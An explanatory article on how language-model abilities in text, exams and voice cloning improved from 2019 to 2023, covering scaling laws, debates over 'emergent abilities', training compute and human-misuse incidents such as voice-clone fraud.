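# Capability jumps in language models from 2019 to 2023: text, voice cloning, phishing and hacking, and why they seemed sudden

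## What does it mean for an ability to appear suddenly?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text will continue. Between 2019, when the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, and 2023, when it released GPT-4, language models went from producing a few passable paragraphs to producing long, coherent documents. In roughly the same period, programs also became able to copy a person's voice from a short recording, run phishing campaigns (deceptive messages that get people to hand over passwords or money) and, towards the end, break into simple computer systems without human help. The first voice-cloning systems came out of research on speech synthesis rather than language modelling.

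Many people, including researchers, saw these jumps as sudden, but they did not always mean the same thing. A large model may do what a small one cannot. A single model may learn a skill during a short part of its training. Scores may rise fast from one year to the next. Or a product may bring an existing ability to millions of people within weeks. Any of these can happen without the others.

### How a language model learns

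Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model takes a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

The model's predictions depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, which start out random. During training, an algorithm called backpropagation compares each prediction with the token that actually followed and works out how to adjust every parameter to make the right token slightly more probable. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, typically made 250,000 such rounds of adjustment, with about half a million tokens in each. Developers don't enter grammar or facts by hand. They choose the training procedure and then have to test the finished model to find out what it can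 do, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers average this over a large body of text. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of 10.8. A model that always gave the right token a 10 per cent chance would have a loss of 2.3.

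They trained models with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss follows a simple curve. When training text is plentiful,

$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$$

where N is the number of parameters (leaving out those that merely encode tokens and their positions) and N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³. A fitted formula of this kind is a scaling law. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, which is a small step. At 1.5 billion parameters the formula gives a loss of 2.3, equivalent to a 10 per cent chance on the right token, and at 3 billion it gives 2.2, equivalent to about 11 per cent. Halving the loss would take some nine thousand times as many parameters.

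Kaplan and colleagues fitted similar laws for the amount of training text and for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, as 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies about 300 billion tokens of text. Researchers use "scale" to mean parameters, data and compute together. Later work has replaced the exact numbers in the 2020 formulas, as CSET notes, but the smooth decline has held up.

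But loss is an average over all the test text, and few users care about it. They want to know whether a model can add, translate or pass an exam. Researchers measure such abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from 57 fields, and blind guessing scores 25 per cent. BIG-Bench has more than 200 separate tests. Researchers often give a model a task through few-shot prompting, which leaves its parameters unchanged. The researcher writes a few worked examples into the input, such as three English words with their French translations, then adds a fourth English word and lets the model continue.

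A model's score on a single task can jump even while its loss falls smoothly. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a given day. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly with little effect on the overall loss.

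### Four kinds of suddenness

A jump between model sizes shows up when researchers line up finished models from small to large and give them all the same test. Three-digit addition is the usual example. Ganguli and colleagues report that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of such sums right, the 13-billion model 8 per cent and the 175-billion model 80 per cent. OpenAI had no GPT-3 model between those last two sizes, a thirteenfold gap, so the figures cannot show how steep the climb was inside it. (How much of the jump comes from the scoring is a separate dispute.)

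Researchers can also follow one model while it trains. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) to study how well models use earlier text. They measured how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th, which has far less text before it. Early in training, the difference was below 0.15. Somewhere between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, it rose sharply to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of the run. For a large model, this is perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training.

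The same ability looks quite different across model sizes. Small and large models all ended up at about 0.4, except for the simplest ones, which have a single layer and never acquire much of the ability. Anyone who compared only the finished models would have seen a flat line and concluded that nothing sudden had happened. The pattern also depends on the measure, because few-shot performance on particular tasks, another way of testing how well a model learns from its input, does improve with size.

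Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined small open models called Pythia in five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. They compared ten versions of each size that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a run's random starting point. In one test, the input lists the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, and the model has to supply the final 9. In the run they plotted, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive saved copies of the model. When the skill appeared varied widely between seeds, and some of the smaller models never learned it. All ten versions learned it at 160 and at 410 million parameters, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The skill therefore appeared abruptly within a run, but the chance of acquiring it grew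 with model size.

How suddenly an ability appears in calendar time also depends on how fast people build models. CSET describes forecasting competitions, with real money at stake, run by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The forecasts from 2021 badly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022, whereas those from 2022 came much closer to the results for 2023. The 2021 miss shows that progress over those twelve months was faster than forecasters expected, but a dated series of scores would be better evidence of its speed. Progress is fast in some years partly because developers add scale quickly. By Wei and colleagues' figures, Google's PaLM of 2022 took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, eight times as many as GPT-3 two years before. An ability that improves gradually with each doubling of compute can still improve a lot in a year if developers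 double compute several times.

Arrival in public use can be the most abrupt kind, and it doesn't require a new model. OpenAI put its chatbot ChatGPT online on November 30, 2022. It had a million users in as little as five days, according to Fortune (2023). The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, as Hu (2023) reported for Reuters in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. Yet the underlying model had finished its main training early in 2022, according to OpenAI (2022). The company then tuned it on sample conversations and people's rankings of its answers, and let anyone use the result for free. The tuning changed how the model behaved, but the public's surprise that winter was largely about something that had existed for months. ChatGPT has kept growing since. It had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and by that November it ran on a much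 newer model, GPT-6 Astra.

### What "emergent ability" means, and where the term comes from

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They measure size by training compute and number of parameters. The definition doesn't refer to dates or products. They point out that better training data may let a smaller model acquire the same ability, so the size at which an ability appears is not fixed.

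They trace the idea to *More Is Different*, a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that one could start from those laws and work out the rest of the world. He wrote that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". One of his examples is a series of molecules. Ammonia, which is very small, turns itself inside out some 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which has the same pyramid shape and twice the weight, flips at a tenth of that rate. Nobody had observed the heavier phosphorus trifluoride flip at any measurable rate, and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms, made by a living thing, never flips. All these molecules obey the same laws, but to describe the sugar chemists need a new concept, handedness, that would make little sense for ammonia.

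That series changes gradually. Anderson also discussed sharp transitions, such as the onset of superconductivity, but his argument does not depend on changes being sharp. Wei and colleagues adapted their general definition of emergence from Steinhardt's 2022 blog post *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, which used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale and "phase transition" only for the sharp ones. Wei and colleagues then merged the two terms. They describe performance that is close to chance up to some threshold and well above chance afterwards, and they call this a phase transition.

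Their one-sentence definition therefore covers more than they intended. CSET points out that it does not mention suddenness, although the rest of the paper makes clear that gradual gains do not count. Read literally, the definition would make a professional basketball player's skills emergent, because the player lacked them at age five.

Researchers also use "emergent" in other senses. *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2023) found at least four uses of "emergent properties" in work on language models. Some researchers mean anything a model can do without explicit training for it, and some mean a property that had no examples in the training data. Neither meaning has much to do with how quickly an ability appears. The complexity scientists Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that emergence requires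 a new and simpler description of a system that still predicts its behaviour, as the equations for a flowing liquid do without tracking each molecule. The change need not be abrupt. On this view, a jump in a test score is weak evidence of emergence, because it doesn't show whether the model's internal organisation has changed. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, agree that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense, though they also find that researchers use Wei and colleagues' definition most. The objection to calling these jumps "emergence" is fair, but the jumps themselves still need explaining.

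The greater risk is confusing changes across model sizes with public events. *Emergence* (2025), a review that ranges from physics to sociology, opens its discussion of language models with the shock of ChatGPT's release, compares it to a phase transition in the field, and credits Wei and colleagues with making that idea rigorous. But their paper came out in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, and compares models of different sizes, so it cannot explain why the public noticed in December.

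The definition also fits some of the four abilities better than others. It suits written text best, because researchers can give small and large language models the same writing task and compare the results. It doesn't help with the early history of voice cloning, because those systems were not language models. The useful evidence there is how many seconds of audio a system needed, what it cost and who could get it. Phishing and hacking depend partly on the model and partly on the people and software around it. A phishing campaign needs addresses and a way to send mail, and a break-in needs tools that carry out the commands a model writes, so either ability can improve while the model stays the same.

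## How fast did machine-written text improve from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and what drove it?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Over that period, its models went from writing an acceptable page once every few tries to passing a simulated bar exam. Most of the improvement came from training compute, which grew about five-thousandfold. The models became able to write prose that casual readers take for human writing early in the period, and fairly gradually. Later gains were mostly in knowledge and reasoning.

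### GPT-2 and its staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. The samples in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) stay on topic for a page or more, though staff chose them by hand.

In the LAMBADA test, a program must supply the last word of a passage, and it needs the earlier sentences to do so. GPT-2 got 63 per cent of the words right, up from a previous best of 59, while people score above 95. The probabilities assigned to the correct words improved much more. Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, fell from 99 to 8.6, equivalent to going from a blind choice among 99 words to one among about nine.

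GPT-2 also repeated itself, switched topics for no reason and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI usually needed a few tries to get a good sample. On subjects that were common in the training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half the samples were reasonable. On technical or obscure subjects, the model could do badly.

OpenAI at first held back the full GPT-2 model because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam and phishing messages. It released four sizes over nine months: 124 million parameters in February 2019, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that OpenAI wanted time to study the risks of each size before releasing the next, and wanted the public to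 get used to distrusting what it reads.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. When OpenAI released the last GPT-2 model in November, it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had no strong evidence that anyone had done it.

The staged release also produced an early measurement of how text quality changes with model size. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's output out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Each step roughly doubled the number of parameters, but the second raised the score by less than a third as much as the first. OpenAI treated the small second gain as a reason to release the full model.

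### Could readers tell?

OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports how well people could spot news articles written by each of the eight. The researchers took 25 headlines and subtitles from the website newser.com and had every model write articles of about 200 words for them. For each model, about 80 people in the United States read a mixture of real and generated articles and judged whether a person or a model had written each one. Answers of "I don't know" did not count. As an attention check, the researchers also ran the quiz with a deliberately bad model, and readers got 86 per cent of those judgments right.

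From the smallest GPT-3 model to the largest, readers' accuracy at spotting machine-written text was 76, 61, 68, 62, 62, 60, 55 and 52 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy generally fell as the models grew, but unevenly. More than half of the total drop came between the two smallest models, and the third model's text was easier to spot than the second's. Each figure's margin of error is about three or four points, which may explain some of the unevenness. The researchers fitted a power law to the results, a curve that falls steeply and then levels off.

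Readers were only three points less accurate at spotting news articles written by the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 than those written by the 13-billion-parameter model. Three-digit addition improved sharply between the same two models, so GPT-3 would have seemed like something new to anyone who judged it by its arithmetic rather than its articles.

The levelling off is partly due to the test itself. Once readers are guessing, better prose can hardly lower their score, so the test could not measure much improvement after 2020. Scores still varied a lot between articles. Readers were right only 12 per cent of the time about a generated story on a split in the United Methodist Church. The easiest to spot, at 61 per cent, was a story about the actor Joaquin Phoenix in which a television host makes the same remark, about changing your mind, three times in a row.

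The researchers put three real news articles in GPT-3's input before it wrote its own, because without them it often treated an opening sentence as a tweet and wrote replies to it. Readers trying to tell its articles from human ones were right 52 per cent of the time, both for short articles and for those of about 500 words. But in longer passages GPT-3 still began to lose coherence, contradicted itself and inserted irrelevant sentences. It also had trouble with simple physical questions, such as whether cheese melts in the fridge.

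*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) compared GPT-2 and GPT-3 by having both write stories, local news and recipes from the same kind of input. The study asked 780 people to judge whether a person or a machine had written each of five passages. Readers were right 57.9 per cent of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9 per cent with GPT-3. The biggest change was in stories, where accuracy fell from 62 to 48 per cent. By this measure GPT-2 was already fairly hard to spot, and readers' remaining eight-point advantage over chance disappeared with GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters.

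These were casual readers, who earned $1.25 for five passages. When they explained their judgments, they mentioned spelling, grammar and style much more often than content, and GPT-3 rarely made grammatical mistakes. Clark and colleagues then gave new groups some quick training, but even the best method, three practice rounds with the answers explained, raised accuracy only to 55 per cent. Better-prepared readers could do more, at least against GPT-2. *Real or Fake Text?* (2022) cites a 2020 study in which trained evaluators reached 71.4 per cent at best on the 774-million-parameter version. So by 2020 a short machine-written passage could pass as human-written to a reader in a hurry, though these tests didn't measure whether it was accurate or useful.

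### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, but withheld the model's size, training data and training compute from its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report relied heavily on exams written for people to measure GPT-4's abilities, and compared it with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213, about 10th percentile | 298, about 90th percentile |
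| LSAT, for US law schools | 149, about 40th percentile | 163, about 88th percentile |
| GRE Verbal (out of 170) | 154, about 63rd percentile | 169, about 99th percentile |
| AP Calculus BC (out of 5) | 1 | 4 |
| GRE Writing (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| AP English Literature (out of 5) | 2 | 2 |
| LeetCode hard programming problems (out of 45) | 0 | 3 |
| AMC 10 mathematics contest (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |

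OpenAI did not train GPT-4 for these exams. Some of the questions had appeared in its training text, so the company also scored each exam without them and reported the lower result.

The gains from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 were very uneven. GPT-4 did far better on the bar exam and in calculus, slightly worse in one mathematics contest, and no better on the GRE writing test or two AP English exams. Those last three are scored on scales of five or six points, which are too coarse to show small improvements, so GPT-4 may still have written better than GPT-3.5. OpenAI also showed people answers from both models to 5,214 prompts without telling them which was which, and they preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2 per cent of the prompts. However, they were judging the whole answer, including whether it was correct and did what the user asked, and not just the writing.

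The weaknesses OpenAI listed also changed, from repetition and wandering topics in GPT-2 to invented facts, reasoning errors and confident wrong answers in GPT-4. In one test, when asked for the surname of a rock singer called Elvis who was the son of an actor, GPT-4 chose Presley instead of the correct answer, Perkins. A mistake like this is harder to spot than a wandering paragraph because the reader has to know something about the subject.

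GPT-4's bar exam result got the most publicity, but its reported percentile is probably too high. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, points out that the exam's administrators publish no percentiles, so people convert scores using old charts from Illinois. GPT-4's score of 298 is near the 90th percentile on the February 2019 chart. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and the median score was about 264 in February, compared with about 282 in July. On a July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

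Martínez then estimated that GPT-4 would be at the 62nd percentile of people taking the exam for the first time, and between the 45th and 48th of those who passed. On the essays alone, it would be at the 42nd percentile of first-time takers and the 15th of those who passed. These last estimates assume that scores follow a bell curve. He reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubted how the essays had been graded. The researchers who ran the original test reject his lower percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. His case against the February chart is still strong, because February test-takers are an odd group to measure anyone against.

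None of this changes the rise from 213 to 298 points, but it does show how a percentile can make steady progress look like a leap. Human scores cluster in the middle, around 282 in July, so a model that improves by the same number of points each year will stay in the low percentiles for a while and then quickly overtake most of the candidates.

### Compute and better methods

OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's training compute, so the best available figure comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. Epoch estimated it from the likely hardware and the length of the training run, and labels the result low-precision. *GPT-4 Predictions* notes that Epoch's data also includes a figure for GPT-3. Epoch puts GPT-2 below 10²³ FLOP. The table's more specific number for GPT-2 is a common rough estimate and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

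| Model | Announced | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth since previous model | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | about 4 × 10²¹ | | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | about 80 times | about 30 times |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | undisclosed | about 2.1 × 10²⁵ | about 67 times | about 4.5 times |

Over the whole period of 4.08 years, compute grew about 5,250 times, which gives a yearly factor of

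$$\left(\frac{2.1\times10^{25}}{4\times10^{21}}\right)^{1/4.08}\approx 8.2$$

If GPT-2 really used half as much compute as the table has it, the factor is closer to 10.

Growth in training compute slowed sharply after GPT-3, from about 30-fold a year to about 4.5-fold, largely because GPT-2 was small for its time. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaGo Master had passed 10²³ FLOP in 2017, at least 25 times GPT-2's total, but no language model reached that scale until 2020. Much of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was therefore language models catching up with a scale of training that was already possible. Epoch AI tentatively suggests a similar explanation for a slowdown across the whole field: early experiments were small for the available hardware, and growth beyond about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters.

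GPT-4's training took 90 to 100 days. By December 2025, a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 training runs of that size a month, as Lee reported in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025).

Developers also got more out of each operation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 test results from models built between 2012 and 2023 to estimate how much compute it took to reach a given level of performance. The amount halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, better methods over the 49 months from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would have had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 70, with a range from 11 to about 900. Using the middle value, GPT-4's training was equivalent to about 370,000 times GPT-2's, and raw compute accounts for two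 thirds of that growth when counted in doublings. Ho and colleagues also found that compute contributed more than methods over their whole period.

That calculation assumes that efficiency improved steadily and helped large and small models equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues dispute this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and measured how much compute each one saved. Most cut compute by less than half, and the combined saving from all those they tested was less than a factor of ten. Including other innovations from the literature still kept the total below a factor of 100 at small scale, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.

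They found most of the missing gain in two changes whose benefits grow with scale. The first was the switch from LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward, to transformers, which can look back at every earlier token directly. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The second was a change in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 formulas favoured bigger models, so GPT-3 had fewer than two tokens of training text per parameter. In 2022, research on a model called Chinchilla showed that text and parameters should grow at the same rate.

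At 2023 compute levels, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain over an LSTM. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla change another 3.7, and these factors multiply. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so dividing out the 352 leaves less than a factor of ten for everything that came later, compared with the factor of 70 that a steady halving implies. Their estimate excludes better training data, which they think may be worth up to a factor of three, and extrapolates a long way from models with at most 29 million parameters. Even so, it makes raw compute look even more important. It also suggests why progress in methods seemed so regular. The compute behind notable models grew about 4.1 times a year, so any method that works better at scale would have appeared to improve each year even if the method itself hadn't changed.

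### Three points on a curve

GPT-3 used about six doublings more compute than GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about six more than GPT-3. On average, compute doubled every four months over this period. If OpenAI had released a model at each doubling, the public would have seen about eleven models between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law shows what the missing models would have looked like. The 10 per cent chance on the right token that it gives for GPT-2's size becomes 20 per cent at GPT-3's. The models in between, each twice the size of the last, would have scored about 11, 13, 14, 15, 17 and 19 per cent. Someone who tried all eight would notice a slow climb, and someone who tried only the first and last would find that the figure had doubled. (This is only an illustration, since the formula came from models no larger than GPT-2.)

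Some models came between the main GPT releases, but few people used them. They included Nvidia's large copy of GPT-2, the smaller versions of GPT-3, and a series of Google models built before GPT-4. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, GPT-3.5 scored 70.0 per cent, a version of Google's PaLM scored 70.7, and another Google model with extra tuning scored 75.2. GPT-4 then scored 86.4. Researchers who had followed the published results saw a big improvement of 11 points over the best earlier system, but the change was much larger for someone who had last tried a language model in 2020.

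Comparing GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 cannot show whether an ability improved gradually or appeared suddenly between releases, as three-digit addition may have done. There is better evidence for prose, because readers judged text from eight sizes of GPT-3 and their judgments showed no sudden change at the largest sizes. OpenAI could also predict GPT-4's loss from much smaller models.

In 2020, readers could identify articles by the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 60 per cent of the time. In 2026, *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl) found that 1,054 participants could not reliably tell machine-written news from human writing, even when the model was about the same size, at 7 billion parameters.

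## How did voice cloning go from laboratory to cheap public service?

In 2018, Google researchers could clone a voice from five seconds of audio, but the result sounded only roughly like the person. By 2023 the likeness was much closer, and a start-up, ElevenLabs, let anyone who signed up clone a voice from a recording of just over a minute. The length of the recording is therefore a poor measure of progress, since the 2023 public service needed more audio than the 2018 laboratory system.

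### Google's system of 2018

Before 2018, developers who wanted a synthetic copy of a person's voice usually needed tens of minutes of their speech. *Voice Cloning* (Azzuni and El Saddik, 2025) distinguishes two methods that need less. In few-shot cloning, developers give an existing speech model a little more training, using up to five minutes of the new voice. In zero-shot cloning, they leave the model unchanged and give it a short clip to imitate.

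Jia, Zhang and colleagues at Google built a zero-shot system from three separately trained neural networks (*Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, 2018).

The speaker encoder turns a clip of someone's voice into a list of 256 numbers. Google trained it on 36 million voice-search recordings from 18,000 people to produce similar lists for clips of the same person and different lists for clips of different people. The recordings didn't need transcripts, and background noise did no harm. The synthesizer takes the text and the 256 numbers and produces a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the speech has at each pitch from moment to moment. The vocoder then converts the spectrogram into a sound wave, one value at a time, with at least 16,000 values per second of speech.

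The researchers cloned a new voice by giving the encoder about five seconds of it. They asked people to rate the results from 1 to 5, using speakers that none of the networks had been trained on. For naturalness, the clones scored 4.12 on one set of voices and 4.20 on another, against 4.42 and 4.49 for real recordings. They did much worse on likeness, scoring 3.03 and 3.28, against 4.33 and 4.67 for two real recordings of the same person. Recordings of two different people of the same sex scored about 2, so the clones' scores were a little less than halfway between those for a stranger and those for the same person. The clones had the right sex and pitch but often the wrong accent.

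Likeness rose from 2.85 with one second of audio to 3.31 with three, but longer clips did not raise it further. Jia and colleagues attributed this limit to how little information about a voice fits into 256 numbers. Increasing the number of speakers in the encoder's training from 1,200 to 18,000 raised likeness from 2.23 to 3.03, with smaller gains at the sizes in between.

As a safety measure, the team also checked that the clones were easy to tell from real voices. A separate speaker-recognition network sorted recordings of ten real people and their ten clones with an error rate of under 3 per cent.

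Others soon copied and extended the design. Corentin Jemine, a student at the University of Liège, published a free version in 2019. VITS (2021) merged the synthesizer and vocoder into one network. YourTTS (2022) came with a trained model that anyone could download, and it became the benchmark for later systems. But developers still trained the part that produces speech on at most about 600 hours of recordings, mostly clean ones with accurate transcripts.

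### Treating speech as a language

In January 2023, Wang, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced VALL-E in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023). The system dropped the spectrogram and handled speech the way GPT-3 handles text.

Raw sound does not suit a language model, which predicts the next item from a fixed list. Ten seconds of audio at the quality the researchers used contain 240,000 numbers, each with 65,536 possible values. The researchers therefore used a neural codec, a program others had built to compress audio for sending over networks. It cuts sound into 75 frames a second and describes each frame with eight codes, each chosen from a list of 1,024. The first code gives a rough approximation of the frame, and each later code corrects the error left by those before it. Ten seconds of sound become a grid of 750 by 8, or 6,000 codes,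 which the codec can turn back into sound.

To clone a voice, the user supplies a three-second recording, its transcript and the new text. Software converts both texts into phonemes, the separate sounds of the language, and the recording into a grid of 225 by 8 codes. A first model then predicts the first code of each new frame, one frame after another:

$$p(c \mid x, s) = \prod_{t} p(c_t \mid c_{<t},\, s,\, x)$$

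Here x stands for the phonemes, s for the codes of the three-second sample, and c_t for the code of frame t. Each prediction draws on the text, the sample and the codes generated so far. A second model fills in the other seven codes of each frame in seven passes, each covering all the frames at once. Finally, the codec converts the codes into sound.

This is similar to few-shot prompting. The model treats the three-second sample as the start of a passage and continues it, and the most likely continuation is in the same voice. When the researchers left the sample out of the first model's input, an automatic measure of voice similarity fell from 0.585 to 0.236, even though the second model still had the sample. VALL-E also copied features it wasn't designed to copy, such as the echo of a room or an angry tone.

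The new method could use far more training data. Wang and colleagues trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people, a hundred times as much as the largest earlier sets, and had speech-recognition software write the transcripts. They explicitly took the idea from text models, whose training data had grown from 16 gigabytes to about a terabyte in a few years. Google's encoder had already been trained on some 40,000 hours of audio (36 million clips of around four seconds), but it only produced the 256 numbers. In VALL-E, the part that generates the speech was trained on the 60,000 hours. The models were small. By the usual rule of thumb, each has about 150 million parameters, a tenth as many as GPT-2, and training ran on 16 graphics chips.

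The table gives the likeness scores from the three main papers. LibriSpeech contains audiobook recordings, and VCTK contains short sentences spoken in a wide range of accents. Each team recruited its own raters, so a clone's score is best compared with the score for real recordings in the same row.

| System | LibriSpeech: clone | LibriSpeech: real | VCTK: clone | VCTK: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
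| Google, 2018 | 3.03 | 4.33 | 3.28 | 4.67 |
| YourTTS, 2022 | 3.45 | 4.50 | 3.70 | 4.29 |
| VALL-E, 2023 | 4.38 | 4.50 | 3.81 | 4.29 |
| VALL-E 2, 2024 | 4.61 | 4.13 | 4.42 | 4.47 |

On the audiobook voices in LibriSpeech, VALL-E closed nearly all of the gap in likeness between YourTTS and real recordings. On the accented voices in VCTK it gained only 0.11, although YourTTS had an unfair advantage there because it had trained on most of the speakers. Naturalness improved less. On a scale from −3 to 3, listeners preferred VALL-E to YourTTS by 0.12 on LibriSpeech and by 0.23 on VCTK. They preferred real recordings to VALL-E by 0.17 on LibriSpeech but had no significant preference on VCTK, where the sentences are shorter and some of the real recordings are noisy. The tests were small, with 40 speakers in one and 60 in the other, and only six people judged likeness.

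The largest single jump in the technical record came with both a change of method and a hundredfold increase in data, so the paper's results cannot show how much each contributed. Later work suggests that the last part of the increase mattered little. In *VALL-E 2*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a successor on different amounts of audio and found that 10,000 hours gave nearly the same results on audiobook voices as 50,000.

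VALL-E sometimes slurred, skipped or repeated words, and could get stuck in a loop. VALL-E 2 fixed this mainly by changing how it picks each code. It normally chooses among the few most probable codes, but if its choice has appeared too often in the last ten frames, it draws from all the codes. With this change, speech-recognition software made no more mistakes on the clones than on real speech.

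Chen and colleagues announced that VALL-E 2 had reached "human parity", though only on the LibriSpeech and VCTK datasets. The naturalness ratings support the claim well. Listeners rated VALL-E 2 0.03 above real audiobook recordings, while the original VALL-E, retrained on the same data, scored 0.27 below them. The likeness scores are harder to interpret. Listeners thought VALL-E 2's clones sounded more like the sample than a second real recording of the same person did, but the retrained VALL-E also beat the real recordings, 4.45 to 4.13. A clone probably has an advantage here because it copies the sample's room acoustics and mood, while another recording of the person may differ in both.

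Listeners were better at telling clones from real recordings when they had more audio to compare. When the VCTK sample lasted ten seconds instead of three, they gave the best version of VALL-E 2 a score of 4.26 for likeness and the real recordings 4.74. Speaker-recognition software also rated the clones as less similar to the person than real recordings. Microsoft said it had no plans to release VALL-E 2 to the public.

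### From fraud reports to a $5 subscription

The public record starts with a crime in March 2019. *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (The Wall Street Journal, 2019) reports that criminals phoned the head of a British energy company and imitated his boss, the chief executive of its German parent. They told him to send €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he did. According to the security company Sophos, he recognised the slight German accent and the "melody" of the voice.

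The evidence that software made this voice comes from the victim's insurer, Euler Hermes, which did not name the companies. The insurer may be right, but Google's zero-shot system from the year before could not reliably reproduce an accent. If the criminals used software, they may well have trained it on longer recordings of the boss. A good human mimic could also have produced the voice.

Four years later, cloning a voice required no special skills. ElevenLabs, founded by a former Google engineer and a former Palantir strategist, opened a test version of its service in January 2023. Users could sign up quickly and clone a voice from a clean recording of more than a minute. On the last weekend of the month, members of the web forum 4chan posted clips of imitated celebrity voices making racist and violent remarks. Vice reported that in one clip, an imitation of the actor Emma Watson read from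 *Mein Kampf*. The flood of clips came "just days after" the release, according to AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023).

ElevenLabs said it could trace any clip to the user who made it, and that it was considering further safeguards, such as asking for payment details or proof of identity, or checking every cloning request by hand.

ElevenLabs was already running a public test of its service in January, the month the VALL-E paper was published, so it could hardly have built the service from that paper. ElevenLabs also needed a voice sample some twenty times as long as VALL-E's three seconds. This was no obstacle to 4chan users cloning celebrities' voices, since hours of recordings were available.

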